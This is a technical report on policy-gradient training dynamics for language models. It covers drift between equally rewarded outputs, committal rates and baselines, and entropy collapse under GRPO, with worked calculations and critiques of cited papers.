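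For a softmax policy trained by REINFORCE, the analogy with genetic drift fails when an output's probability is near 0 or 1. A small change in the log-ratio changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of the change per update is about 4η²r²p³(1 − p)³ rather than proportional to p(1 − p). For an output with a 1% share and η = 0.1, the typical change per update is 0.01 under the direct rule and 0.0002 under the softmax rule. A softmax policy also never gives an output a probability of exactly zero, whereas a gene variant can disappear completely and return only through a new mutation.

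Cross's learning rule, from economics, replaces η in the direct rule with the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If both actions always earn the same reward, one of them takes over as described above. But the rule has no baseline and always moves towards the chosen action, while a policy-gradient update moves away from a sampled output with a negative advantage. Cross's rule also adjusts probabilities rather than logits, so its certain takeover doesn't carry over to the softmax rule.

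Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO to a Pólya urn. In the simplest version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. If the urn holds n balls before the draw, the share p of a colour changes by

p → p + (1[drawn] − p)/(n + 1)

where 1[drawn] is 1 if the ball has that colour and 0 otherwise. This is the direct rule with a step size that shrinks as the urn fills. The early draws have a lasting influence, but the later ones move the shares too little for either colour to take over. From one ball of each of two colours, the share converges to a random value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A colour ends up with more than 90% in only a fifth of cases, and no colour's share goes to 100%.

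Lochab and colleagues say the urn has the same rich-get-richer dynamics as GRPO. A common colour does gain more balls on average, but its expected share stays constant. The urn shows how luck can create a lasting imbalance between equal options, but it has no push towards the leading output. Its steps also shrink, so it doesn't reproduce the takeover that a constant step size produces under the direct rule.

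### Diffusion equations for training

When each update is small, a diffusion equation can replace the individual steps. It describes the motion as an expected part plus continuous random shocks. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give this version for the probabilities of the outputs:

dp_i = F_i(p) dt + (1/√B) (√p_i dW_i − p_i Σ_k √p_k dW_k)

F_i is the expected motion, B is the batch size, and the dW terms are independent random shocks. For two outputs with no expected motion, the variance of p per unit of time is p(1 − p)/B, as in a Wright–Fisher population of B gene copies. In their model, GRPO does not, on average, favor any correct answer over another, so they conclude that its policy drifts until it fixes on one answer or a small subset. They expect the shocks to make little difference for STaR, which collapses in their model even without noise.

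Fixation does follow from this equation when F is zero among the correct answers, but the equation has two weaknesses as a description of GRPO. It uses the noise of the direct rule, which is much stronger for rare outputs than the noise of an ordinary softmax update. This noise also doesn't depend on the rewards, so it keeps its full size when every answer in a group is correct, whereas GRPO makes no update in that case.

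Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derive a diffusion equation for the natural policy gradient with two actions. This is the method whose expected update preserves the ratio of equally rewarded outputs. With one sample, it adds ηr/π(a) to the logit of the sampled output *a*, which to first order in η moves the probabilities exactly as the direct rule does. If both actions have mean reward r and reward variance σ², and the baseline is b, their equation gives the probability x of one action a variance per update of

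η²x(1 − x)[σ² + (r − b)²]

and a mean change of

(η²/2)(1 − 2x)[σ² + (r − b)²]

Fabbricatore and Palyulin liken the first expression to genetic drift and the second to mutation, since the second pulls x back towards one half. They infer that a large learning rate pushes a policy away from pure strategies, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar infer that noise pushes a policy towards them. When the rewards are equal, the two forces in Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equation balance, and in the long run x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

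The diffusion equation becomes unreliable when either output's share is close to zero, because it assumes that every step in the logits is small. With η = 0.1, a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, sampling an output that has a 1% share raises its log-ratio by 0.1/0.01 = 10 and lifts its share above 99%. This rarely happens, because each time the policy samples the other output, the rare one's odds fall by about 10%. As under the direct rule, there is a 90% chance that the rare output never appears again. One output is therefore certain to take over eventually, although the diffusion equation predicts that the policy will keep wandering forever.

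A method that favors no output on average can thus still come to favor one in a single run. With a fixed step size, one sample per update and no baseline, noise in the natural gradient causes the policy to settle permanently on one output, while noise in the ordinary gradient produces long leads that are never quite permanent.

### The almost-sure collapse theorem

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) includes a stronger theorem in an appendix. The policy chooses among K good outputs with reward 1 and one bad output with reward 0, each with its own logit. It is trained with REINFORCE without a baseline or with GRPO, using a sufficiently small step size and no KL penalty. The theorem states that, with probability 1, the share of the most likely good output converges to 1.

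The first half of the proof, about the bad output, is sound for REINFORCE. Sampling a good output lowers the bad output's logit, and sampling the bad output changes nothing because its reward is zero. The logits have a constant sum, so as the bad logit falls, at least one good logit must stay high enough that the bad output's probability goes to zero.

Dang and colleagues argue that any bounded update rule with two properties ends with a single good output holding all the probability. First, among good outputs, a more likely one gets an expected logit change at least as large as that of a less likely one. Second, the random part of the update does not vanish before one output dominates.

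The fair game between two outputs is a counterexample to that general claim, provided that equal expected changes satisfy the first property. Both expected logit changes are zero and the variance stays positive until one output dominates, but the lead still switches between the outputs infinitely often.

The error is in the direction of one inequality. Let u be the change in the leader's log-ratio over a rival during one update. The proof works only if the rival's odds against the leader shrink on average, which means E[exp(−u)] must be below 1, but it shows instead that E[exp(u)] is above 1. When the mean of u is zero, both expectations are above 1 because the exponential curves upwards. In the tied example with η = 0.1, u is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, so E[exp(−u)] = 1.005. The rival's odds therefore rise by half a percent on average, even though its log-odds do not change on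 average.

While the policy still produces the bad output, the push gives u a positive mean, so the inequality can hold. For small steps, it requires roughly that E[u] exceed half of E[u²]. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, the push fades as errors disappear, but the noise doesn't. With η = 0.1 and two good outputs at 60:40, the inequality fails once the error share drops below about a quarter. A smaller η moves this threshold, but errors go to zero, so every run with a fixed step size eventually crosses it. Dang and colleagues' argument therefore does not prove the REINFORCE half of the theorem.

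The GRPO half is more plausible. A group with no errors causes no update, so the push and the noise both shrink in proportion to the error share. In groups of eight with η = 0.1, a 60:40 split and rare errors, the push is nearly 70 times as large as the noise term in the condition. The condition still fails close to an exact tie, where the push is zero, so a complete proof would have to show separately that noise moves the policy away from the tie, after which the push can finish the collapse.

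### Three tied outputs

Lochab and colleagues tested this directly. In the toy setting described earlier, they also ran GRPO starting with the three correct outputs exactly tied, again for 300 steps with five seeds. Each wrong output had a background weight of 0.01 before normalisation.

All five runs collapsed towards one correct output, while the total probability of correct outputs stayed high. Three runs collapsed towards the first correct output, and one towards each of the other two. If each output were equally likely, a 3–1–1 split in some order would occur about a quarter of the time, so the result gives no reason to suspect a bias, though five runs would reveal only a large one. The collapse was slower than in the runs with unequal starts.

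The experiment supports the claim that collapse does not need an initial lead. Lochab and colleagues also say that GRPO amplifies whichever output the first batch happens to favour, but their count of final winners doesn't test this, since a later batch could easily reverse a small first lead. The experiment also doesn't show that noise alone can produce the collapse. The policy began with some probability on wrong outputs, so once noise had put one good output ahead, the push towards the leading output could widen the gap.

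A rough calculation indicates how much of the work each cause does in GRPO. Take two tied correct answers and one wrong answer with a 50% share, and train on groups of eight with η = 0.1. The variance of the log-ratio per update, averaged over possible groups, is

4η²q(1 − q)(ε − ε^G)/G

where G is the group size, q is one correct answer's share of the correct probability, and ε is the error share. Adding this up while errors fall from 50% to 0.05% gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 if the push is ignored. The corresponding split is 54:46, far from a collapse.

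The push can turn such a lead into a large one. A run that began at 53:47 with 50% errors would reach 73:27 under the exact gradient by the time errors had fallen to 0.14%. In these conditions, noise determines which answer gets ahead, and the push causes most of the lead's later growth. Noise matters more with larger steps or smaller groups. Lochab and colleagues give no learning rate for their toy set-up and specify the group size only as K, so the same calculation can't predict how fast their runs should have collapsed.

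### What scales or stops the drift

Halving the step size η divides the noise variance per update by four. But the policy then needs twice as many updates to make the same expected progress, so the variance accumulated over that progress falls by half. Averaging the gradient over B independent samples divides the variance by B. For the same expected progress, the accumulated variance is therefore proportional to η/B. In the fair game with η = 0.1, averaging over eight samples raises the mean time to a 90:10 split from 600 to about 4,800 updates. Under the direct rule, the half-life rises from 69 to about 550 updates.

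The number of answers sampled for a prompt is the batch size that matters for that prompt. Lochab and colleagues trained language models on batches of 512 answers, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts. If a prompt is a puzzle with two solutions, only eight samples in the batch give direct evidence of how the model splits its answers between them.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the noise, because the variance scales with the square of the advantage. With a constant reward of 1 and a baseline of 0.8, the variance is 4% of its value without a baseline. With a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the drift stops. In the fair game, all the noise came from rewarding outputs that did no better than average. Adding 10 to every reward wouldn't change how the objective ranks policies, but without a baseline it would multiply the variance by 121. A baseline can't remove randomness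 in the rewards themselves, which is the σ² in Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equation.

Such randomness occurs when a grader makes mistakes. If every answer is now correct but the grader rejects 10% of them at random, a group of eight has a 57% chance of at least one rejection. GRPO then lowers the logits of the rejected outputs and raises the others, even though there is nothing left to learn. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse, because a single rejection produces a large negative advantage. The table compares the resulting noise in the log-ratio of two tied correct answers, for groups of eight and a gradient averaged over the group.

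| Training condition | Noise variance relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Constant reward of 1, no baseline | 100% |
| Constant reward of 1, baseline of 0.8 | 4% |
| GRPO, all answers correct, perfect grader | 0% |
| GRPO, all answers correct, grader rejects 10% at random | 57% |
| The same without division by the standard deviation | 8% |
| GRPO, 5% of answers wrong, perfect grader | 5% |
| The same without division by the standard deviation | 0.7% |

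These figures assume that the grader rejects the two correct answers equally often. If it accepted one of them more often, that answer would earn a higher average reward, and the policy would move towards it systematically.

Rad and colleagues study the extreme case of a grader that can't tell right from wrong. Their equation for GRPO's error share when there is one good and one bad type of answer is

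dε/dt = −η (D/σ) ε²(1 − ε)²

where D is the rate at which the grader passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If D is zero, the expected motion stops, and what remains is pure drift, as they put it. The averaged equation therefore predicts a policy that stands still, while a policy trained on finite groups wanders. The drift in this case also affects the balance between correct and wrong answers, so a run can lose accuracy by luck. Larger groups slow the drift but cannot supply the missing signal.

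With a perfect grader, GRPO stops drifting when all the answers in every group get the same score, whether they are all correct or all wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong, about 66% of groups of eight contain only correct answers, and if 1% are wrong, about 92% do. Drift caused by a prompt's own samples therefore stops first on easy prompts. The policy then keeps whatever split between correct answers it has reached on those prompts, unless another term in the objective, such as an entropy bonus, changes it.

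A language model, however, uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its answers to another, even one that produces no update of its own. Lochab and colleagues trained their smallest model for two passes over 10,000 problems, so each problem supplied only two groups of eight answers. That is too few for the slow drift calculated above to act on each problem separately. If noise selects a strategy in such a run, it more likely does so by strengthening a habit common to many problems, such as preferring algebra to trial and error, because lucky samples on any of those problems can reinforce it.

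## Can noise make a run settle on a worse output?

When outputs earn different rewards, the exact gradient eventually favours the best one, but a real run learns only from the outputs it samples. If a worse output comes up several times in a row, each sample may make that output more likely to come up again. Whether the streak can last forever depends on how much each sample changes the policy.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this reaction by the committal rate. Suppose the policy samples the same output *a* at every update, and let the gap g = 1 − π(a) be the probability left for all other outputs. The committal rate is the largest power α for which the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t counts the updates. The rate is 1/2 if the gap shrinks like 1/√t, 1 if it shrinks like 1/t, and infinite if it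 shrinks exponentially. If the policy doesn't move, the rate is zero.

### The chance of an endless streak

The chance that a run never samples anything else is the product of the repeated output's probabilities along the streak:

P(no other output ever) = (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)(1 − g₃)…

Suppose a worse output starts at a probability of 50%, and each sample of it halves the gap between its probability and 100%. The chance that a run samples only this output is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, which levels off at 0.289, so about 29% of runs never try anything else, however long they last. If the gap instead shrinks more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the first n samples are all this output is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero as n grows.

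| Samples so far | Chance of only the worse output, gap halves | Chance of only the worse output, gap shrinks like 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 28.9% | 0.1% |
| No limit | 28.9% | 0% |

The product stays above zero exactly when the gaps have a finite sum. The halving gaps add up to 1, whereas 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Mei and colleagues therefore prove that a method is certain to reach the best output only if its committal rate on every worse output is at most 1.

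That condition is necessary but not sufficient. A policy that never updates has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues also describe a natural gradient whose baseline is above the best reward, so it lowers the probability of whatever it samples and never settles. A rate of exactly 1 doesn't even rule out an endless streak, because a gap that shrinks like 1/(t log² t) has that rate and a finite sum.

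### Why the natural gradient can fail for ever

As before, calculations without a cited source are this report's own and assume one independent logit per output. Without a baseline, the natural gradient raises the sampled output's logit by ηr/π(a), which is at least ηr however certain the policy already is. Each time the same output is sampled again, the odds against it shrink by at least a constant factor, so the committal rate is infinite. Mei and colleagues prove that, with positive rewards and no reward noise, every output, including the worst, has some chance of ending up with all the probability.

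That chance depends on how large a lead the worse output has. If the worse of two outputs has ηr = 0.1 and the run starts from a 50:50 split, the better output is never sampled in about 0.2% of runs. From a 99:1 split in favour of the worse output, the figure is about 90%, the same as with equal rewards. A run that starts at 50:50 can also settle on the worse output later, if an unlucky series of samples gives that output a large lead.

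REINFORCE's steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain, so the gap falls only like 1/t, as in the fair game. With two outputs, it approaches 1/(2ηrt). The committal rate is therefore 1 and every streak ends, but a streak may last very long if the step size is large. Once the gap is small, the chance that it shrinks tenfold before another output appears is about 10^(−1/(2ηr)), which is 0.001% for ηr = 0.1 and 79% for ηr = 5.

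With exact gradients, the ranking of the two methods is reversed. The natural gradient approaches the best output exponentially fast, while the ordinary gradient does so only at the rate 1/t. Mei and colleagues show that other methods also trade speed against the certainty of reaching the best output. Their theorem covers methods for which repeatedly sampling the best output raises its probability at least as much as any other sequence of samples. If such a method commits equally fast to the best output and to some worse one, it can't both be certain to reach the best output and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t.

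One remedy is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. If each run fails independently with probability 29%, five runs all fail only 0.2% of the time. Mei and colleagues also attribute the seed sensitivity of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO takes its clipping, to PPO's origins in the natural gradient. This argument is looser, because practical PPO uses clipping and a learned baseline, and both can change how fast it commits to an output.

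### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves that REINFORCE on a finite list of outputs reaches the best one with probability 1, even when the rewards are noisy. The step size can stay constant but must be small. With K outputs, rewards between −R and R, and a smallest difference Δ between any two mean rewards, the theorem uses

η = Δ² / (40 K^(3/2) R³)

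The expected shortfall from the best reward is then at most C/t. The proof relies on the noise fading as the policy nears certainty, which is also what slows commitment. The variance of the sampled gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the length of the true gradient, so the noise doesn't overwhelm the progress.

The constant C is proportional to 1/E[c²], where c is the lowest probability that the best output has during the run, so C can be very large. In a problem constructed for a companion theorem, the policy's expected reward stays below the highest reward by at least 90% of the gap between the two highest rewards, for a time inversely proportional to the best output's initial probability.

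*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the limit on the step size. Its proof starts by noting that an output sampled only finitely often keeps a finite logit. If the run eventually sampled only one output, that output's logit would also stay finite, because its steps shrink with the gap. All the probabilities would then stay above some positive level, so the other outputs would keep appearing, which is a contradiction. At least two outputs must therefore appear infinitely often. The worst of these has a below-average reward and loses its probability, then the next worst does, until only the best remains.

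Both theorems assume that no two outputs have the same mean reward. A reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong violates this whenever a prompt has more than two possible answers. *Small steps no more* leaves the case of ties open but expects convergence there too. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* suggests that one of the tied outputs would eventually dominate, since the expected update widens any lead one has over another. The best outputs together may well take all the probability, but the policy can't always converge to one of them, because in the fair game between two equally rewarded outputs the lead switches between them infinitely often.

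The theorems also assume that each output's logit is a separate parameter. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the arbitrary-step-size result to logits that are linear functions of shared parameters, but only if the features describing the outputs meet certain conditions. A language model's logits share parameters in a far more complicated way.

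A run that is certain to converge on the best output eventually may still take a very long time. *Small steps no more* includes a test with four outputs whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The older theorem would allow a step size of about 0.00007 for this problem. The test used step sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten runs of a million updates at each. All the runs at 1 and 10 converged quickly. One of the ten runs at 100 and three of the ten at 1,000 were still far from the best reward at the end, although the other runs at those step sizes came closer to it than the runs with smaller steps.

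Guarantees on regret, the total reward lost during training, require much smaller steps. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the regret over n updates by a multiple of K log K · log n/η, provided that η is at most of order Δ²/(D log n), where Δ and D are the smallest and largest reward gaps between the best output and a worse one. With Δ = 0.1, D = 1 and a million updates, this limits η to about 0.0007, up to a constant factor. Lattimore calls the requirement disappointing, but it can't simply be dropped, since *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) cites a 2025 result that regret can grow faster than log n when the step size exceeds the reward gap. That result doesn't contradict *Small steps no more*, because the rate in that paper applies only after an unspecified and possibly very long time.

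### Waiting for a rare output

An output with probability q appears at least once in a batch of N samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for pass@k. This is about Nq when Nq is small. At q = 0.0001 and N = 16, the probability is 0.16%, so the output appears in about one batch in 625. The table assumes that q stays fixed.

| Probability of the output | Mean wait in batches of 16 | Chance that it is absent from 1,000 batches |
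|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 63 | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.01% | 625 | 20% |
| 0.001% | 6,250 | 85% |

A batch here means a set of samples for the same prompt. Many language-model runs return to a prompt only a few times. In the earlier run that gave each problem two groups of eight answers, if a solution's share stayed fixed at 1%, it had an 85% chance of never appearing.

Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible pruning. They argue that once an answer's probability q is far below 1/K, where K is their group size, it gets effectively no gradient signal and can't recover. In their summary of the mechanism, they say only that recovery becomes unlikely, which is easier to defend. The relevant comparison is between q and one over the total number of samples for that prompt, not 1/K, because doubling the group size and halving the number of groups leaves the answer's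 expected number of appearances the same.

An answer's reward also affects whether it can recover. Suppose the only correct answer has probability 0.0001 and a single wrong answer has the remaining probability. GRPO trains on groups of 16 with η = 0.1 and averages the gradient over each group. When a group contains one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87, which raises its odds by about 5%. The first few appearances change little, but each gain makes the next appearance more likely, and the correct answer takes over after roughly 13,000 groups. The loss is therefore reversible, but hardly any training run would sample that many groups for one prompt.

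For a rare answer that is as good as the leader, the outlook is worse. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the log-ratio of the rare answer to the leading one changes by

ηA⁺(N_rare − N_leader)/G

where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer, G is the group size, and the two counts are the numbers of times the answers appear in the group. In a group with fourteen copies of the leader, one copy of the rare correct answer and one wrong answer, the rare answer loses ground even though the policy sampled and rewarded it. To catch up, it must outnumber the leader in groups that also contain a wrong answer. This practically never happens at a probability of 0.0001.

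The practical conclusion of Lochab and colleagues therefore holds for equally correct answers under GRPO, but a lack of samples isn't the main reason. More frequent sampling wouldn't help the rare answer recover while the leading answer makes up more of each group. Once there are no more errors on that prompt, only something outside this calculation, such as updates from other prompts, could bring the rare answer back.

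### Equal variance, different outcomes

Researchers usually use a baseline to reduce gradient variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that two baselines with the same gradient variance can lead to different final policies. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε produce equally noisy gradients.

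In this example, two outputs are equally likely and have rewards 1 and 0. For the natural gradient, b* is 0.5. The table gives the change in the log-ratio of the better output's probability to the worse one's, divided by the step size.

| Baseline | Better output sampled | Worse output sampled | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +4 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | 1 | 9 |

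With the low baseline, sampling an output makes it more likely next time, even when its reward is zero. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With the high baseline, sampling an output makes it less likely next time, so an unlucky streak tends to end.

They ran the low-baseline case 100 times at each of three step sizes, with 200 updates per run. The policy settled on the worse output in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, failing more often at larger step sizes. They also prove that if the baseline stays a fixed distance ε from b*, the policy can settle on the worse output when ε is below −1, but converges to the better output in probability when ε is between −1 and 1. The threshold is −1 because b* is close to 1 when the worse output has nearly all the probability. The worse output's advantage is then about −(1 + ε), which is positive only if ε is below −1.

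Chung and colleagues' main experiment used three outputs with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.6%, 11.9% and 87.6%. They ran the natural gradient 15 times with each baseline. With b* + 1/2, where b* is the baseline with the least noise, all 15 runs reached the best output. With b* − 1/2, some runs settled on the second-best output. Some runs also failed to reach the best output with b* itself.

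The failures at b* occur because this baseline can fall below 0.7. When it does, sampling the second-best output makes that output more probable. For the natural gradient, b* is an average of the rewards weighted by 1/π(a), so the rarest outputs count most. At the start the best output is the rarest, and b* is 0.98. If the probabilities become 5%, 94% and 1%, the worst output is the rarest and b* drops to 0.17. With a baseline that always lies between 0.7 and 1, the best output becomes more probable at every update, whichever output the policy samples. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best output with probability 1, despite its higher variance. But setting it requires knowing the two highest rewards in advance.

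The policy's mean reward J is a more practical baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using J as the baseline lowers the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1, while the variance remains unbounded. When one output has nearly all the probability, J is close to that output's own reward, so its advantage is close to zero. Suppose the most likely output has reward 0.9 and probability 99%, a wrong output has reward 0 and probability 0.9%, and the best output has reward 1 and probability 0.1%. Then J is 0.892, and a sample of the most likely output has an advantage of 0.008, compared with 0.9 without a baseline.

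With this baseline, the natural gradient reaches the best output with probability 1 even when the rewards are noisy. However, the theorem for noisy rewards uses a step size that depends on the true mean rewards, which a learner doesn't know. Convergence can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 outputs, the best output had a mean reward of about 0.97. The second-best had a mean reward of about 0.95 and started with 88% of the probability, and the policy took about eight million updates to leave it.

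The same reasoning gives committal rates for the other updates. For the two mean-reward baselines, the table lists the worst case, in which the repeated output earns more than the average of the rest.

| Update | Gap after t repetitions | Committal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, no baseline | shrinks exponentially | infinite |
| Natural gradient, mean-reward baseline | about 1/t | 1 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | about 1/t | 1 |
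| REINFORCE, mean-reward baseline | about 1/√t | 1/2 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | unchanged | 0 |

GRPO has a rate of zero because a group of identical answers causes no update. In this simplified setting, GRPO can't lock in a wrong answer by repeating it, although it may take very long to find the right one.

Chung and colleagues found similar effects in a task with many steps. An agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two nearer rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. Over 50 runs per baseline, the policy's entropy fell faster with low baselines than with high ones of equal variance. With b* − 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Agents trained with higher baselines earned more reward and kept more entropy, but they didn't fully converge to the best route.

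A mean-reward baseline can also slow REINFORCE down. In simulations with ten outputs, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* started the best output at 3% or 2% and found that a baseline equal to the average past reward delayed its rise. The paper's explanation is that when the baseline is close to the leader's reward, each sample of the best output raises its logit by less. But the baseline also removes the small drop in the best output's logit each time the leader is sampled, and the two effects cancel on average, so noise is a more likely cause. A rare output's expected gain grows with its probability, so an early lucky rise can speed up its later growth, and such rises are larger without a baseline.

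## What happens to language models trained without an entropy bonus?

Most of the results so far assume a separate logit for each output, so we can't use them to work out how fast a language model's output narrows in practice, or how much of the narrowing is a loss of strategies. Several teams have measured this in runs without an entropy bonus, mostly by tracking entropy per token and sometimes by comparing pass@k before and after training.

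### Most of the fall comes early

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming problems, using GRPO and related algorithms without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The models, which had previously learned only to predict text, came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy over 2,400 gradient steps happened in the first 200. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

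*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B started near 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and then approached zero.

Cui and colleagues found that one equation with two fitted coefficients, a and b, describes each of their runs:

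R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is the accuracy on test problems and H is the entropy per token. The term exp(H) is an effective number of next tokens, averaged over positions, and equals 1.28 when H is 0.25 nats. Accuracy rises linearly as this number falls and reaches b − a at zero entropy, which Cui and colleagues regard as a ceiling. They fitted the coefficients to the first 36 steps and predicted the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

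They conclude that the policy trades entropy for reward, but the fit doesn't establish this. A model that stops giving wrong answers loses entropy and gains accuracy at the same time, whether or not it also loses strategies. Also, all the points in a fit come from one training run, in which both quantities change quickly at first and then level off. For a run that starts at 0.25 nats, the equation is nearly a straight line: by the time entropy has fallen 73%, the policy has made 75% of the available gain.

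The ceiling is less fixed than the equation implies. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so the later updates learn from a slightly outdated policy. Xu and colleagues compared eight updates per batch with a strict on-policy version that makes only one. Entropy collapsed almost identically in both, yet average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 45.5% with eight updates and 50.1% with one. Both versions used the same model and training data, so those two factors and the exhaustion of entropy can't by themselves determine the final accuracy. Cui and colleagues themselves don't regard the relation as universal, because other teams saw different entropy curves with other models or with training data from another policy.

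### Why entropy falls when likely answers are good

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula that they adapt from a 2025 derivation by Liu. Calculations below that name no source are again this report's own. With one logit per output, a small rise in θ_a changes the entropy at the rate −π_a(log π_a + H). Since the average of log π_a under the policy is −H, the bracket measures how far the log-probability of output *a* lies above the average. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives

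ΔH ≈ −Σ_a π_a(log π_a + H)Δθ_a = −Cov(log π_a, Δθ_a)

The covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when the logits of likely outputs rise relative to those of unlikely ones. Under the exact policy gradient, Δθ_a is ηπ_aA_a, where A_a is the advantage, so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π_a, π_aA_a)

The natural gradient removes the factor π_a in front of the advantage. With or without this factor, entropy tends to fall when likely outputs have high advantages.

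Suppose a policy gives output A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and only A is correct. The mean reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. With η = 0.1, the logit of A rises by 0.016 and that of B falls by 0.016. A's log-probability is 0.277 above the average and B's is 1.109 below it. The covariance is therefore

0.8 × 0.277 × 0.016 + 0.2 × (−1.109) × (−0.016) = 0.0071

Entropy falls by this amount, from 0.500 to 0.493 nats. If B were the correct answer instead, the covariance would be negative and entropy would rise until the outputs were equally likely, then fall as B became more likely.

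The formula covers the whole distribution, including wrong answers, so it alone isn't enough to identify mode collapse. In the earlier example, where the correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20% and a wrong answer has 50%, the first exact-gradient step raises entropy because it moves probability away from the wrong answer, which is the most common output. The same step also widens the more common correct answer's lead over the other.

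The formula also omits random drift, because it keeps only terms proportional to the step size. In the fair game between two tied outputs, the covariance of the expected update is zero. But entropy is highest at the tie, so a step of 0.1 in the log-ratio lowers entropy by about 0.00125 nats whichever output the policy samples.

To test the formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with on-policy GRPO and treated each complete answer as one output. The covariance stayed positive and was largest early on, when entropy fell fastest. It was also larger on easy prompts, where the model's likely answers are more often correct. The test supports the claim that the curves for covariance and entropy change have similar shapes. It doesn't support the abstract's description of the match as exact, because they divided each answer's log-probability by its length and compared the result with entropy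 per token.

### One sampled token at a time

An actual update acts on sampled outputs. If the policy samples output *a* with advantage A, REINFORCE changes the entropy by approximately

−ηA[π_a(log π_a + H) − Σ_b π_b²(log π_b + H)]

The table applies this to the policy with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The last column uses Xu and colleagues' estimate, −ηA(1 − π_a)²(log π_a + H), which they adapt from earlier work and apply to each token.

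| Sampled output | Advantage | Change in entropy | Xu and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (80%) | +1 | −0.089η | −0.011η |
| Likely (80%) | −1 | +0.089η | +0.011η |
| Rare (20%) | +1 | +0.355η | +0.710η |
| Rare (20%) | −1 | −0.355η | −0.710η |

Rewarding a likely output or punishing a rare one lowers entropy, while the opposite updates raise it. The estimate has the right signs in this example but gives too much weight to rare outputs.

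Xu and colleagues added up their estimate over all tokens in each update. The total was strongly negative during the first 50 steps and then moved towards zero, in line with the measured entropy. They also examined clipping in Clip-higher, a variant of GRPO that lets an update raise a token's probability further before the upper limit applies. Tokens that hit the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, and those that hit the lower limit would mostly have lowered it. An upper limit therefore removes some updates that would counteract the collapse, and Clip-higher keeps more of them by raising the limit. Collapse doesn't require clipping, though, because the strict on-policy runs never reach the clipping limits and their entropy collapsed as fast as under standard GRPO.

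A small fraction of tokens may account for much of the fall in entropy. For the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues multiplied each token's deviation from the average log-probability by its deviation from the average advantage. The product averaged 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%.

These extreme tokens are probably rare tokens in wrong answers rather than likely tokens in correct ones. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a likely token's log-probability can exceed the average by at most roughly the entropy per token. The advantage in a group of eight answers is at most about 2.65, so a likely token could reach a product of 5.65 only if the entropy were above 2 nats per token, far more than the 0.25 that Xu and colleagues measured in a related model. The products are also only a rough guide to each token's effect on entropy, because they compare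 tokens at different positions in the text, whereas the covariance formula compares alternatives at the same position.

### The balance between successes and failures

Every policy-gradient update combines a push towards successful answers with a push away from failed ones. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, argue that the balance between the two determines how fast entropy collapses. They write m_S and m_F for the total weight that an update gives to successes and failures, and extend the covariance formula to

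ΔH ≈ η[(m_S − m_F)H − Cov(A, log π)]

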